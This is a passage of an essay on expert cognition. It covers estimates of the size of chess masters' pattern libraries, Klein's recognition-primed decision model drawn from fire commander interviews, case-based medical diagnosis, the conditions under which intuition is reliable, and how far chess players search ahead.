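Chassy and Gobet checked whether anyone could remember so much by looking at an earlier study of two strong masters. The masters could tell whether a position came from one of their own games with 97 and 89 per cent accuracy, and a database held just over 400 games by each. If they knew all the moves of the games they recognised, each had memorised about 30,000 half-moves, so three times as many seems possible. But recognising a position is easier than remembering what to play in it.

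Some players may also find known moves without having learned them, by following general principles. Chassy and Gobet calculated that someone choosing at random among the moves a master might play would follow a given line for 18 half-moves about once in 26,000 attempts. But the tree contains a great many lines, so someone who plays sensible moves would stay inside it for longer than this figure suggests. The depths in the table therefore probably include some moves that players worked out at the board.

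### Whether a chunk includes its place on the board

Dennis Holding, a psychologist who wrote a book on chess skill in 1985, thought the estimate of 50,000 was far too high. He believed that skill depends more on search, and suggested that a chunk might record only how pieces relate to each other, such as a bishop that attacks a knight while a pawn protects it. One chunk could then cover both White and Black, which would halve the number. It could also cover the same group of pieces anywhere on the board, which would reduce the number further. Holding thought as few as 2,500 chunks might explain the recall results.

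A group three squares wide and two deep fits on the board in 6 × 7 = 42 places, so on geometry alone, merging all the copies of each group could easily shrink a library to a twentieth of its size. But Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, pointed out that Holding was wrong about colour. Simon and Gilmartin's program already stored matching White and Black patterns as one chunk, so the estimate of 50,000 could not be halved again.

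They also argued that a group of pieces changes its meaning when it moves. A white bishop on e3, with a pawn on d2 behind it, controls nine squares on an otherwise empty board. If the bishop moves to h7 and the pawn to g6, the pawn still defends the bishop, but the bishop controls only one square and is nearly useless.

Saariluoma had already tested whether players store a pattern's location on the board. When he swapped two quarters of a real position, players who saw it for five seconds remembered the swapped quarters even less well than random boards. They might have ignored the parts that looked odd, so he also built boards from quarters of four different games, keeping each quarter in its original place. Players recalled these boards about as well as real positions.

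Gobet and Simon wanted boards on which the pieces moved but the relations between them stayed the same, so they used mirror images. They showed positions in four forms:

1. The position as it occurred in the game.
2. The position with the two sides exchanged, so that White's pieces stood as Black's had, and the reverse.
3. The position reflected from left to right.
4. The position with both changes.

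These changes preserve every attack and defence. They also preserve the true value of the position, except in the rare case where a player still has the right to castle. But reflecting a board from left to right makes it look unfamiliar, because it moves the kings away from their usual side. In 10,500 recent games, more than 80 per cent of kings stood on the three right-hand files after 20 moves, and only 6 to 10 per cent on the three left-hand files.

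Gobet and Simon first tried the boards on a simplified CHREST whose chunks all included exact squares. They then showed each board for five seconds to 25 players (five masters, 11 experts and nine class A players). None of the players seemed to notice that the positions had been altered. Exchanging the sides made little or no difference to recall, but reflecting the positions from left to right reduced it in every group.

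| | Pieces recalled without left-right reflection | Pieces recalled with it | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3% | 62.9% | 14.4 |
| Experts | 49.7% | 38.6% | 11.1 |
| Class A | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7.0 |
| All 25 players | | | 10.3 |
| Simulation, average of 14 nets | 64.3% | 52.9% | 11.4 |

If chunks recorded only relations, reflection should have made no difference. It did make a difference, which is good evidence against the extreme form of Holding's proposal. The agreement between 10.3 and 11.4 is also impressive, because the program's chunks were all tied to particular squares.

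The experiment removed Holding's main reason for choosing a lower number, but it is weaker evidence for 50,000 chunks. In the simulation, the fall in recall stopped growing once the net had 2,500 nodes, so its size can't distinguish a library of 5,000 chunks from one of 50,000. The program also got credit for every piece in any chunk it recognised, with no penalty for mistakes. Gobet and Simon could therefore compare its recall across the four kinds of board, but could not use it to estimate how many chunks a person has.

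It is also consistent with less specific chunks. Reflecting the board changes directions as well as locations, so a pawn that defended the bishop on its right now defends one on its left. A chunk that recorded relations and their directions, but no squares, would therefore fail to match a reflected board. Gobet and Simon admitted that any change to the board that alters location also alters something else. A player whose chunks did not record location would still need to remember where each group stood to rebuild the board, which may be harder when a castled king is on the unusual side.

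Masters still recalled 63 per cent of the reflected boards, far more than anyone recalls of a random one. The simulation also kept most of its recall, because many small groups are common on both sides of the board, so the masters' result doesn't necessarily favour abstract chunks. Gobet and Simon accepted that masters have some general chunks, since masters know concepts such as the fork. They suggested that players also store specific versions, which are faster to recognise because they don't need to be fitted to the case.

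An expert need not have a separate response for each pattern. Gobet and Simon noted that many different chunks may lead to the same general plan, such as attacking the king. A player could therefore know 50,000 patterns but have far fewer responses to them.

### Linhares's case for abstract chunks

Alexandre Linhares, a Brazilian researcher, has argued for abstract chunks on different grounds. In *Understanding Our Understanding of Strategic Scenarios*, Linhares and Brum (2007) found that players see strong similarity between positions that look very different, provided the pieces play the same roles in both. This was the sorting study whose instructions Bilalić and Gobet criticised. In *Questioning Chase and Simon's (1973) 'Perception in Chess'*, Linhares and Freitas (2010) argued that chunks must contain meaning, and that a theory of patterns on squares cannot explain how experts understand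 a position. They gave the example of an endgame in which one can move all the pieces several squares in any direction. Experts told them that the result was "the very same position".

Lane and Gobet (2011), in *Perception in Chess and Beyond*, replied with counterexamples. Shifting the pieces in that endgame down and to the left leaves Black with no legal move, and the game is a draw instead of a win for White. Another of Linhares's positions contains a smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The mate works because the king is in a corner, so White no longer wins if the whole group is shifted towards the middle of the board. Lane and Gobet also cite an experiment in which players who had learned this mate on one side of the board could not apply it to the mirror image.

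But they conceded that most shifts of the endgame would leave it unchanged, and that small tactical patterns often carry over. Someone who learns that a white pawn on d4 can take a knight on e5 should also know that a pawn on e4 can take a knight on f5. CHREST has no natural way to make that step because its chunks are tied to squares.

These two patterns show how much the count depends on the level of abstraction. A white pawn can stand on six ranks. Allowing for the edges of the board, each rank has 14 combinations of pawn and target, so a library that stores exact squares needs 84 entries for what one general rule covers. The smothered mate works only in the corners, so a general rule would replace at most four entries. How far abstraction shrinks the whole library depends on how many chunks resemble the pawn capture and how many resemble the mate, which nobody has measured.

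Linhares's experiments show that experts can see what two positions have in common, but not how they do it. A player might store one abstract pattern that fits both positions, or two specific patterns that lead to the same idea. If the patterns are abstract, the number stored could be much smaller than 50,000, but if they are specific, it could be just as large, with a second layer of concepts on top.

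### Why the number grows so quickly

Whatever a chunk contains, stronger players need many more of them for a modest gain in recall. Gobet and Simon tested their simplified program at net sizes up to 70,000 nodes and found that

recall = *a* + *b* × log(number of nodes),

where *a* and *b* are constants. This formula accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variation on each of the four kinds of board. Under a logarithmic rule, each tenfold increase in the net adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 10,000 chunks to 100,000 helps no more than going from 100 to 1,000.

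A simple explanation is that a few patterns are very common and most are rare. Words behave like this. In a long English text, the second most common word appears roughly half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on, a regularity known as Zipf's law after the linguist George Zipf. Suppose that chess has 50,000 patterns whose frequencies follow the same rule. The *k* most common patterns then make up a share of all occurrences equal to

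(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000).

The sum on top grows almost exactly with the logarithm of *k*, so the share does too.

| Most common patterns known | Share of all occurrences covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 66% |
| 10,000 | 86% |
| 50,000 | 100% |

This is only an illustration, because the total of 50,000 and the exact 1/rank rule are assumptions, and chunks overlap in ways that words do not. But it shows how learning common patterns first can produce a logarithmic curve. The first thousand patterns cover two thirds of what comes up, while the last 40,000 cover only 14 per cent.

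The table also shows why estimates of library size are so uncertain. A tenfold difference in patterns changes recall by only about 20 percentage points, so a small difference in recall changes the estimate greatly. Chase and Simon's master recalled about 64 per cent of one set of middle games and 81 per cent of a quieter set. That 17-point gap would correspond to seven times as many patterns, even though the same person recalled both sets. Running the simulation on the same boards as the player reduces this problem, but the estimate is still sensitive to small differences in recall. CHREST also recalled almost 20 points less when Gobet and Simon switched off its template slots, so a program without slots might need about ten times as many chunks to recall as much.

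Recall tests also give more weight to patterns that appear often, which may not be the ones that matter most. A master might encounter a certain sacrifice once in 500 games and win because of it, but knowing that pattern would add almost nothing to a recall score.

### The library in megabytes

We can also judge these numbers by how much storage they would take. There are 12 kinds of chess piece, six for each colour, and 64 squares, which gives 768 ways to put one piece on the board. Identifying one of 768 possibilities takes 9.6 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A chunk of five pieces takes 48 bits, and 50,000 chunks take 2.4 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. A library of 300,000 chunks would take 1.8 megabytes.

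The 0.30 megabytes covers only the patterns. A position has about 32 legal moves on average, so attaching one suggested move to each chunk takes five more bits and raises the total to 0.33 megabytes. Plans and judgements would need more, but I have no good way to estimate how much, so the calculation leaves them out. Chunks that share pieces could share storage, which would lower the total. The 98,410 opening moves need only five bits each, or about 0.06 megabytes altogether, because the moves before each one already determine the position.

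Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi made a similar calculation for language in *Humans Store about 1.5 Megabytes of Information during Language Acquisition* (2019). Their best estimate for an adult English speaker was about 12.5 million bits, roughly five times the figure for 50,000 chess chunks. Word meanings made up nearly all of it, at about 300 bits for each of some 40,000 words. The chess figure is lower mainly because it covers the shape of each pattern but not its meaning. If each chunk also carried 300 bits of meaning, 50,000 chunks would take more space than everything the speaker knows about the language. They put syntax, the part of language most like a compact procedure, at under a thousand bits, less than a ten-thousandth of the total.

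In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult has stored about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, in memory as a whole. He based this on experiments on how quickly people take in words and pictures, and how much they forget. A library of 50,000 chunks would be about a four-hundredth of that total, and one of 300,000 chunks about a seventieth. These ratios are rough because the estimates use different definitions of information, but even the largest number of chunks estimated for a master would take up little of an ordinary memory.

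### What the estimates count

The estimates of how many chunks a player holds are counts of nodes in a computer model that recalls about as much as a person does, not direct measurements of human memory. A different model could match the same recall with a different number of nodes, as the change from MAPP to CHREST shows.

Even within one model, the count depends on how the program organises its patterns. CHREST reaches a large chunk through smaller ones, and each step is a node, so one five-piece arrangement may add several nodes to the total. Counting only the nodes at the ends of the branches would give a smaller total for the same network.

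A brain may not store patterns as separate entries. If many patterns share the same connections between nerve cells, counting them may be like counting the hills in a landscape, where the answer depends on how large a bump must be to count as a hill. The model's count would still be a useful measure of how much a player has learned, but it would not be the number of separate items in the player's memory.

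Opening moves are the exception, because players can write them down. Chassy and Gobet note that players used to keep their repertoires in notebooks and now usually keep them in computer databases. A researcher could count the moves in such a database and test how many the player remembers.

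## How recognition leads to a decision

A stored pattern helps an expert only if it leads to an action, and players in a recall test do not have to act. In the 1980s the American psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed officers who command crews at fires and often have only seconds to act. They used the interviews to develop the idea of a recognition-primed decision, in which a person recognises a situation as typical, checks the first action this suggests and takes it without comparing options.

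### The fire commander study

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 officers who had at least 12 years' experience and an average of 23. The officers described 32 unusual incidents that had tested their skill as commanders: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked what the officer had known, wanted and considered at each step. Each interview took about two hours.

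The researchers divided each incident into decision points, moments when the commander could have done something else, even if the commander had not noticed the alternative. If a commander could not think of an alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes they suggested an option themselves. The researchers found 156 decision points and sorted them by how the commander had arrived at the action.

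| How the commander arrived at the action | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised a typical kind of situation | 10 | 114 | 124 |
| Remembered one particular earlier incident | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Compared two or more options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Worked out a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

The first two rows add up to 127 decision points, or 81 per cent. Commanders compared options at fewer than 12 per cent of decision points, and when they did, they usually judged the options on a single factor, such as safety or speed. They made 78 per cent of their decisions in under a minute. Most officers did not feel that they had made decisions at all. Klein and colleagues had expected commanders to compare just two options at a time, and had thought even that was a radical idea.

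At the pumping station fire, the local fire chiefs recognised the situation at only 45 per cent of decision points, compared with 87 per cent in the other incidents. An oil tank had ruptured in the middle of winter, and the burning oil made a wall of flame over 50 feet high. The chiefs had never seen anything like it and took a week to contain it. One recalled that "our heads were like stone". Consultants who had fought fires of this size saw immediately what to do. This suggests that commanders depend on patterns from their own experience, since a general method of fighting fires should have helped the local chiefs too. But the local chiefs also made many of these decisions in groups, with hours to talk, and people in that position may compare options however much they know.

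The researchers also had a category for simple rules that a novice could follow, and found no examples. A novice couldn't follow even a rule as short as "If the roof is about to collapse, get out", because a novice can't tell when a roof is about to collapse. At a fire in a plastics factory, a crew reported that the roof felt spongy. All roofs feel spongy to inexperienced people, so the commander went up to check, and then ordered everyone off. A compact procedure for fighting fires would need a step such as "check whether the roof is spongy", which only someone who remembered many other roofs could carry out.

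Klein and colleagues admitted that once a rule includes judgements like this, they could hardly distinguish following the rule from recognising a pattern. The interviews are therefore evidence of how rarely commanders say they compare options, but not of whether they rely on thousands of patterns or on a smaller number of rules with complicated conditions.

### The recognition-primed model

Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, describes the process roughly as follows:

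1. The commander looks at the situation and tries to recognise what kind it is. If this is unclear, the commander may try to think of a story that would explain all the facts.
2. A commander who recognises the situation also knows which cues to watch, what should happen next, which goals are realistic and what people usually do in such a case.
3. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out the usual action in this particular place. Klein calls this mental simulation.
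4. If the action works in imagination, the commander orders it. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to repair it. If that fails, the commander drops the action and imagines the next most typical one.

Many decisions stop after the second step. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes a commander who sees that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor of an apartment building, and calls for more crews. Other decisions include a round of mental simulation. At a car crash, the crew were shouting for a hydraulic cutter to free an unconscious driver, but the commander noticed that the roof supports had already broken. The commander imagined pushing the roof off and lifting the driver out, imagined it again, and then gave the order.

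In one rescue, the commander went through every step. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign on a highway overpass, and two firefighters had climbed out to hold her arms and legs. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. But the woman was face down, and the commander imagined turning her over and realised that it would endanger her and the crew. Fastening the harness from behind would have strained her back. The commander then considered a strap that rescuers also use routinely, but it too fastened from the front. The commander could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew.

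The commander then thought of a ladder belt, which firefighters wear to avoid falling off ladders. It fastens from behind with one buckle, so the commander sent for it. All this took less than a minute, and the commander never compared one option with another. The belt turned out to be a poor choice because it was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. The woman slipped through it, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that a rope tied around her wrists would have been better.

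The commander drew the first two ideas directly from stored patterns. But the commander had never used a ladder belt in this way, and arrived at that idea, and at the reasons for rejecting the harness, by working out what would happen to a body in that position. The model therefore combines stored patterns with a more general ability to imagine consequences, much as the templates in chess memory combine a fixed core with open slots.

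A commander can also recognize that something is wrong. In another incident, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on the apparent source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house became very hot and strangely quiet. The officer didn't know why this was happening but ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", while Klein and colleagues inferred that the combination of heat, quiet and ineffective water did not match an ordinary house fire. Their explanation is plausible, but the officer could not confirm it.

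Simon had already argued that people often satisfice, meaning they look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. But someone who checks options one at a time could go through many bad ones before finding one that works. Klein argues that experienced people usually think of a workable option first. His model depends on this claim, which interviews with fire officers can't test.

### Memory, coding and video

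The study relied on what officers remembered, and 11 of the 32 incidents had happened more than three years earlier. A commander who considered an alternative for half a second might not remember it. People are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. Klein and colleagues tried to reduce these problems by asking what officers had seen and heard at particular moments, instead of simply asking why they had acted. They also asked about comparisons first, so an officer who wanted to please them would probably have reported too many comparisons. Even so, they treated the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

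The researchers who proposed the model also judged which decisions fitted it. Coding an incident took three to seven hours, and they did not measure whether two people would code it the same way. Colleagues did read and question each analysis. The researchers had also expected a different result, which makes it less likely that they coded incidents to fit what they hoped to find.

I find Klein and colleagues' definition of a decision point more troubling. Their total of 156 includes moments when only a novice would have seen a choice, and adding more of these would raise the share of decisions made without any comparison. In their discussion, they report that they identified more than one option at only 28 points, and that commanders compared options at 16 of these (18 in their table). So commanders rarely thought of several options, but when they did, they compared them more than half the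 time.

Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) later studied footage from cameras worn by commanders at 33 real incidents in the UK. They coded the footage independently and also played it back to the commanders, who described what they had been thinking. The commanders most often went straight from assessing the situation to acting, although official guidance at the time was to make a plan in between.

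This agrees with the first half of Klein's model. But Cohen-Hatton and colleagues found little evidence that commanders thought ahead about the consequences of their actions, which is what mental simulation is supposed to do. Perhaps most of the incidents were simple enough to need no simulation. Klein's interviews may also have made simulation look more common than it is, because officers chose unusual incidents and had time to reconstruct their reasoning.

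Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, compared commanders' choices with an official standard. UK commanders must normally follow written procedures but may depart from them in some cases, such as to save a life. In a simulator, 43 commanders dealt with two incidents. In one, five children had fallen into a sinkhole, and the guidance allowed commanders to act before specialist teams arrived. The other was a contained fire in a high-rise flat, where they had no good reason to depart from procedure.

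Ten commanders departed from procedure at the sinkhole, and 23 at the flat fire. Butler and colleagues had predicted this pattern because stress tends to make people rely on rules, and the sinkhole was indeed more stressful. Familiarity may also explain the difference. A commander who has seen many flat fires may recognise one that a single crew can handle, and skip the second crew that the procedure requires. Few commanders have seen children in a sinkhole, so most have no typical action of their own to use. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the stressful incident was also the unfamiliar one.

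### The first move that comes to mind

In the fire study, Klein and colleagues examined how commanders made decisions. They did not measure whether the decisions were good, though they mention errors of judgement in some incidents. Klein later argued that researchers can use experts' strategies as the standard when a task has no single right answer. That standard may be useful for training novices, but it can't be used to test whether the experts themselves decide well.

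In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) asked 16 skilled players to think aloud about four difficult positions, and noted the first move each player mentioned. The positions came from games that panels of grandmasters had analysed. The panels had awarded points to the moves they thought playable, which provided an independent standard for judging the players' moves.

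| | Moves with grandmaster points | Moves without points | Share with points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All legal moves | 20 | 104 | 16% |
| First moves mentioned | 41 | 23 | 64% |

The players' first ideas were far from random. They named a playable move 41 times out of 64, whereas random choice would have produced about ten. They also gave their first moves high ratings when they rated all the legal moves, but this is weaker evidence because people may favour a move they thought of first.

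Random choice is an easy standard to beat, because many legal moves in a typical position lose a piece or do nothing useful, and even a weak player can avoid some of these. The experiment also did not compare the first move a player thought of with the second and third. If later ideas are just as good, players have no special reason to trust their first.

In a 2022 experiment by Medvegy and colleagues with 34 chess players, including grandmasters, the players' first candidate moves were better than their second, and their second better than their third. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 92 weaker players, whose average rating was below 2,000. These players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and then four minutes to calculate and make a final choice.

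Experts rated these players' first moves slightly higher on average than their later ones, but the difference could have been due to chance. The players kept their first move as their final choice in only 37 per cent of cases. They kept it more often in strategic positions (47 per cent), which call for long-term plans, than in tactical ones (28 per cent), where a player must deal with immediate threats.

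Together the two experiments suggest that the order in which moves come to mind becomes a useful guide only at a high level of skill. We would expect this if the order depends on a large store of learned patterns, although four positions are too few to show how much skill is needed. Raab and colleagues had expected stronger players to list fewer moves because they would trust their first idea, but players with higher ratings tended to list more. They may have listed more because they think of moves faster and had only 45 seconds. The instructions also asked for alternatives, so we can't tell from this experiment how many moves players consider when nobody asks for them.

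### Diagnosis by resemblance to an earlier case

Doctors also often recognise a condition without working through a list of possibilities. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) includes the case of a banker with attacks of agonising facial pain. One doctor suspected stress, a dentist replaced two fillings, and another dentist did a root canal. The attacks continued until the banker saw a neurologist, who recognised trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder, within five minutes. The doctor and dentists could reason as well as the neurologist, but had probably seen far fewer cases.

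Doctors might remember a general picture of each disease or a collection of individual patients. To investigate this, Lee Brooks, Geoffrey Norman and Scott Allen showed doctors photographs of skin disorders and later asked them to diagnose the disorders in new photographs (*Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, 1991). Some of the new photographs looked like an earlier photograph of the same disorder. Others showed a disorder the doctors had seen earlier, but in a form that looked different.

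The doctors were more often right when the new photograph resembled the earlier one, even if they had seen the earlier one two weeks before. If they had used only a general rule for each disorder, the earlier photograph should have helped equally with similar and dissimilar photographs of that disorder. Their memory of a particular case must therefore have influenced the diagnosis. The same influence could cause mistakes when two different disorders look alike.

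This seems to conflict with the fire study, where officers mentioned a particular earlier incident at only three of 156 decision points. At one of the three, a commander saw a billboard near a burning roof, remembered one that had fallen off a building, and moved the crowd back. Klein and colleagues suggest that officers have seen so many similar fires that the memories have merged into a general type. But Brooks and colleagues could compare the doctors' accuracy on the two kinds of photograph, so the doctors didn't need to notice that they were remembering a case. Fire officers may also use single cases without realising it. If so, an expert's pattern library contains individual cases as well as general types, and we can't rely on experts to tell us which they use.

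### When intuition deserves trust

In the 1997 report, Klein suggests comparing options instead of relying on recognition when people are inexperienced, have plenty of time, must justify their choice to others or need the best option rather than a workable one. In the 1970s, for example, researchers helped Denver choose a type of bullet for its police by comparing the options systematically. The choice had to satisfy both police officers and citizens, and there was time to deliberate.

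Whether an expert's intuition is likely to be right is a separate question. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for research on errors of judgement, worked on it with Klein for several years. They had expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that we should trust intuition only when two conditions hold:

1. The situation must be regular enough that cues people can notice predict what will happen.
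2. The person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

A regular situation can still involve luck. Poker players can't know the next card, but the odds are stable and a player can learn from thousands of hands. Chess meets both conditions well, because the rules never change and a bad move often leads to a loss within minutes.

Kahneman and Klein drew on a 1992 review in which the psychologist James Shanteau compared how well experts perform in different occupations. Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants did well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, university admissions officers and people who select staff did poorly, and in some of these fields simple statistical formulas predict better than the professionals do.

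The two conditions help to explain these failures. Stock pickers have trouble with the first because other investors have usually seen the same cues, and the price already reflects them. Admissions officers have trouble with the second because they learn only years later how the students they accepted have done, and almost never learn how the rejected ones would have done.

One profession can include both reliable and unreliable intuitions. A psychotherapist sees straight away how a patient reacts to a remark, but may never find out whether the treatment helped in the long run. The therapist may feel equally sure when predicting either. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel certain about patterns that predict nothing.

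People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. The doctor examined patients by feeling their tongues, without washing between patients. This gave them the disease, and each new case seemed to confirm the doctor's skill.

Fire commanders meet the two conditions for some decisions better than for others. Fires follow physical laws, and a commander who sprays water on the right spot should see the smoke begin to turn white within 30 to 60 seconds. But a commander who keeps trying to save a building and loses it can't easily learn whether giving it up earlier would have saved the one next door. Klein and colleagues noticed that commanders often keep fighting a fire for too long.

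## How much experts calculate as well as recognise

A fire commander who imagines fastening a harness to a casualty is looking one step ahead. Chess players often look further. Look-ahead search means working out possible moves and replies before choosing, and every strong player does some of it. Psychologists disagree about how much of a master's advantage comes from it. Simon and Gobet argued that recognition accounts for most of the skill, and that masters search well because they use stored patterns to decide where to look. Holding, who thought the estimate of 50,000 chunks was far too high, argued that masters win mainly because they search further and judge the resulting positions better.

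How much experts calculate affects how much of their skill stored patterns can explain. Look-ahead search is a compact procedure in which a player imagines a move and the reply, judges the result, and repeats. If search explained most of the difference between strong and weak players, an expert's large store of patterns would matter less than its size suggests.

### Patterns inside the search

In Holding's SEEK theory (search, evaluation and knowledge), general knowledge guides the player's search, and recognising particular groups of pieces has no special role. Holding objected that a recognised pattern could at best suggest the next move on the board, and so could not explain how masters look ahead.

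Gobet and Simon replied that Holding had misread the theory. In Chase and Simon's version, a player recognises patterns in imagined positions as well as real ones, roughly like this:

1. A pattern on the board suggests a move.
2. The player imagines the move and updates the mental picture of the board.
3. Patterns in the new picture suggest a reply, and the player imagines that too.
4. The player stops on reaching a position that is familiar enough to judge.

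On this account, recognition and search are parts of one process. Gobet turned it into a computer model called SEARCH. When the model has 150,000 chunks, a number meant to represent a grandmaster, 62 per cent of the moves it searches come from templates, 23 per cent from smaller chunks and 15 per cent from general heuristics. Because Gobet built the model to work this way, the figures show that patterns could supply most of the moves in a search, but not whether they do in people.

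Holding's own evidence included a 1982 experiment with Robert Reynolds. They briefly showed random positions to players ranging from novices to experts, then asked for the best move. Stronger players remembered the positions no better, but they searched more effectively. Gobet and Simon answer that a memory test on the first position does not measure the patterns players recognise later in the search. This is reasonable, since two or three pieces on a random board can still form a fork after a move or two. But it also makes the theory hard to test, because a defender can credit any successful search to patterns in positions the player only imagined.

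### Taking away the time to think

Another way to separate recognition from search is to give players less time. Recognition takes about a second and search takes much longer, so players who depend on recognition should play almost as well when they have to hurry.

In 1988, Roberta Calderwood, Gary Klein and Beth Crandall compared moves from speed chess with moves from games at normal speed. Two grandmasters rated the moves, and quality fell only slightly in the fast games. But in the normal games, the same ratings did not distinguish masters from class B players, who are at least 400 Elo points weaker. The ratings could therefore also have failed to show a large loss of quality from hurrying.

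Gobet and Simon looked instead at matches that Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against whole national teams. Kasparov faced four to eight opponents at once, so he had a fraction of their thinking time on each board. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* gives his median performance in these matches as 2,682 Elo. His official rating in those years was between about 2,700 and 2,800, so playing several games at once probably lowered his performance by about 100 points. Under the Elo formula, a player 100 points stronger than an opponent is expected to score 64 per cent against them. Despite this clear drop, Kasparov still played better with little time than nearly every other grandmaster did with plenty.

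The estimate is rough because Kasparov's performances varied so much. The middle half of them spanned 203.5 points, twice the estimated loss. But the matches have one advantage over most studies of fast chess, because only one side was short of time.

Bruce Burns (2004) analysed results from blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz performance accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variation in players' ordinary ratings, a correlation of 0.9. He concluded that fast processes such as recognition explain much of the variation in skill, though he accepted that search matters too.

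A correlation this high doesn't show that search adds nothing, for three reasons:

1. A correlation compares players with one another and ignores how well they all play. Suppose that time to think adds exactly 300 points to everyone's strength. The ranking would be the same at both speeds and the correlation would be perfect, although everyone would play much worse in blitz. Blitz results would hide the loss, because the opponents are hurrying too.
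2. The same players may be good at both. If patterns guide search, a player with a larger library will recognise more in five seconds and also search better in five minutes.
3. Blitz leaves some time for search. In a game of 40 moves, five minutes comes to 7.5 seconds a move, which is enough to check a short line.

Burns also found that blitz chess narrowed the gaps between players, but less among the strongest. We would expect this if search normally adds to the better player's advantage and very strong players depend on it less.

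### Blunders by grandmasters

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) measured the loss more directly. They took games from six years of a Monaco tournament where leading grandmasters played rapid chess, averaging less than 30 seconds a move, and blindfold chess at about the same speed. They compared these with classical games between the same players, at about three minutes a move. They used a chess program to find blunders, defined as moves at least roughly 1.5 pawns worse than the best one.

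| Type of game | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|
| Classical | 5.02 |
| Rapid | 6.85 |
| Blindfold | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst called the difference between classical and rapid games substantial, and argued that search is more important than Simon's group had claimed. Gobet replied that players made 36.5 per cent more blunders in rapid games, but that the share of moves that were blunders rose by only 0.183 percentage points. If each side makes 40 moves, five classical games contain about two blunders and five rapid games contain about 2.7. A single mistake decides many grandmaster games, so this increase is serious, though modest for a sixfold cut in time.

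Counting blunders also leaves out small errors, which the program's threshold excludes. Gobet notes that grandmasters lose more games through an accumulation of small errors than through blunders. He adds that a few players may have made most of the blunders, and that the statistical test wrongly assumed moves within a game are independent. Curiously, players who could not see the board made hardly more blunders than those who could, and the difference may be due to chance. The blindfolded players may have played more cautiously.

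Gobet also argues that if search were the key to skill, players who could examine only a sixth as many positions should have made many more mistakes. This underestimates how slowly search depth falls. A player who considers *b* moves at each step and looks *d* half-moves ahead has to examine about

*N* = *b*^*d*

positions. With three moves at each step, cutting *N* to a sixth reduces the depth by log 6 / log 3, or about 1.6 half-moves. Even a player who relied entirely on search would therefore still see most of what they saw before. A modest loss of quality is compatible with both theories, and none of these time-pressure studies can settle the dispute.

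### How far strong players look

A more direct test is to count the moves that players consider. De Groot's grandmasters looked hardly any further ahead than his experts, but even the experts were strong players. Gobet repeated the experiment with the same position and 48 Swiss players, 12 at each of four skill levels.

| Players | First moves considered | Positions examined | Average depth in half-moves |
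|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 3.2 | 58.0 | 5.0 |
| Experts | 4.8 | 58.3 | 4.6 |
| Class A | 6.5 | 56.8 | 3.7 |
| Class B | 4.8 | 33.9 | 2.9 |

Masters examined about as many positions as class A players, but they considered half as many first moves and followed each line further. Average depth grew by about 0.6 half-moves for every 200 Elo points, close to the 0.5 that Neil Charness found in 1981 with weaker players and other positions. Holding had predicted the extra depth, and Simon's group had predicted the narrower choice of first moves.

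The deepest line in the experiment, 23 half-moves, came from a class A player. Gobet suggests that this player couldn't judge the positions along the way and so had to keep going until a simple endgame appeared. A master could have stopped much earlier. Stored patterns may therefore make it easier to look further, because the player quickly recognises a next move in each imagined position, but also reduce the need to, because the player can judge a position without following it to the end.

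If players learn which moves go with a pattern before they learn how good the resulting positions are, they should search more deeply as they improve, then less deeply as they improve further. Saariluoma found something like this in tactical positions with a ten-minute limit. Masters examined 52 positions on average while stronger players examined only 23, but the stronger players were just one international master and one grandmaster.

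How far experts search also depends on the difficulty of the position. De Groot's position may have been too easy to show how far a master can look, since a player with enough knowledge can see that White is winning without looking more than nine half-moves ahead. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used more complex positions and found that stronger players searched deeper, faster and through more positions. Strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times as high as in earlier studies. The paper concluded that previous research had "vastly underestimated" how much experts can search, even though Gobet is one of the main defenders of the pattern theory. When the same players had to choose moves in ten seconds or less, they behaved as pattern theories predict. It seems that strong players can search a great deal but often don't need to.

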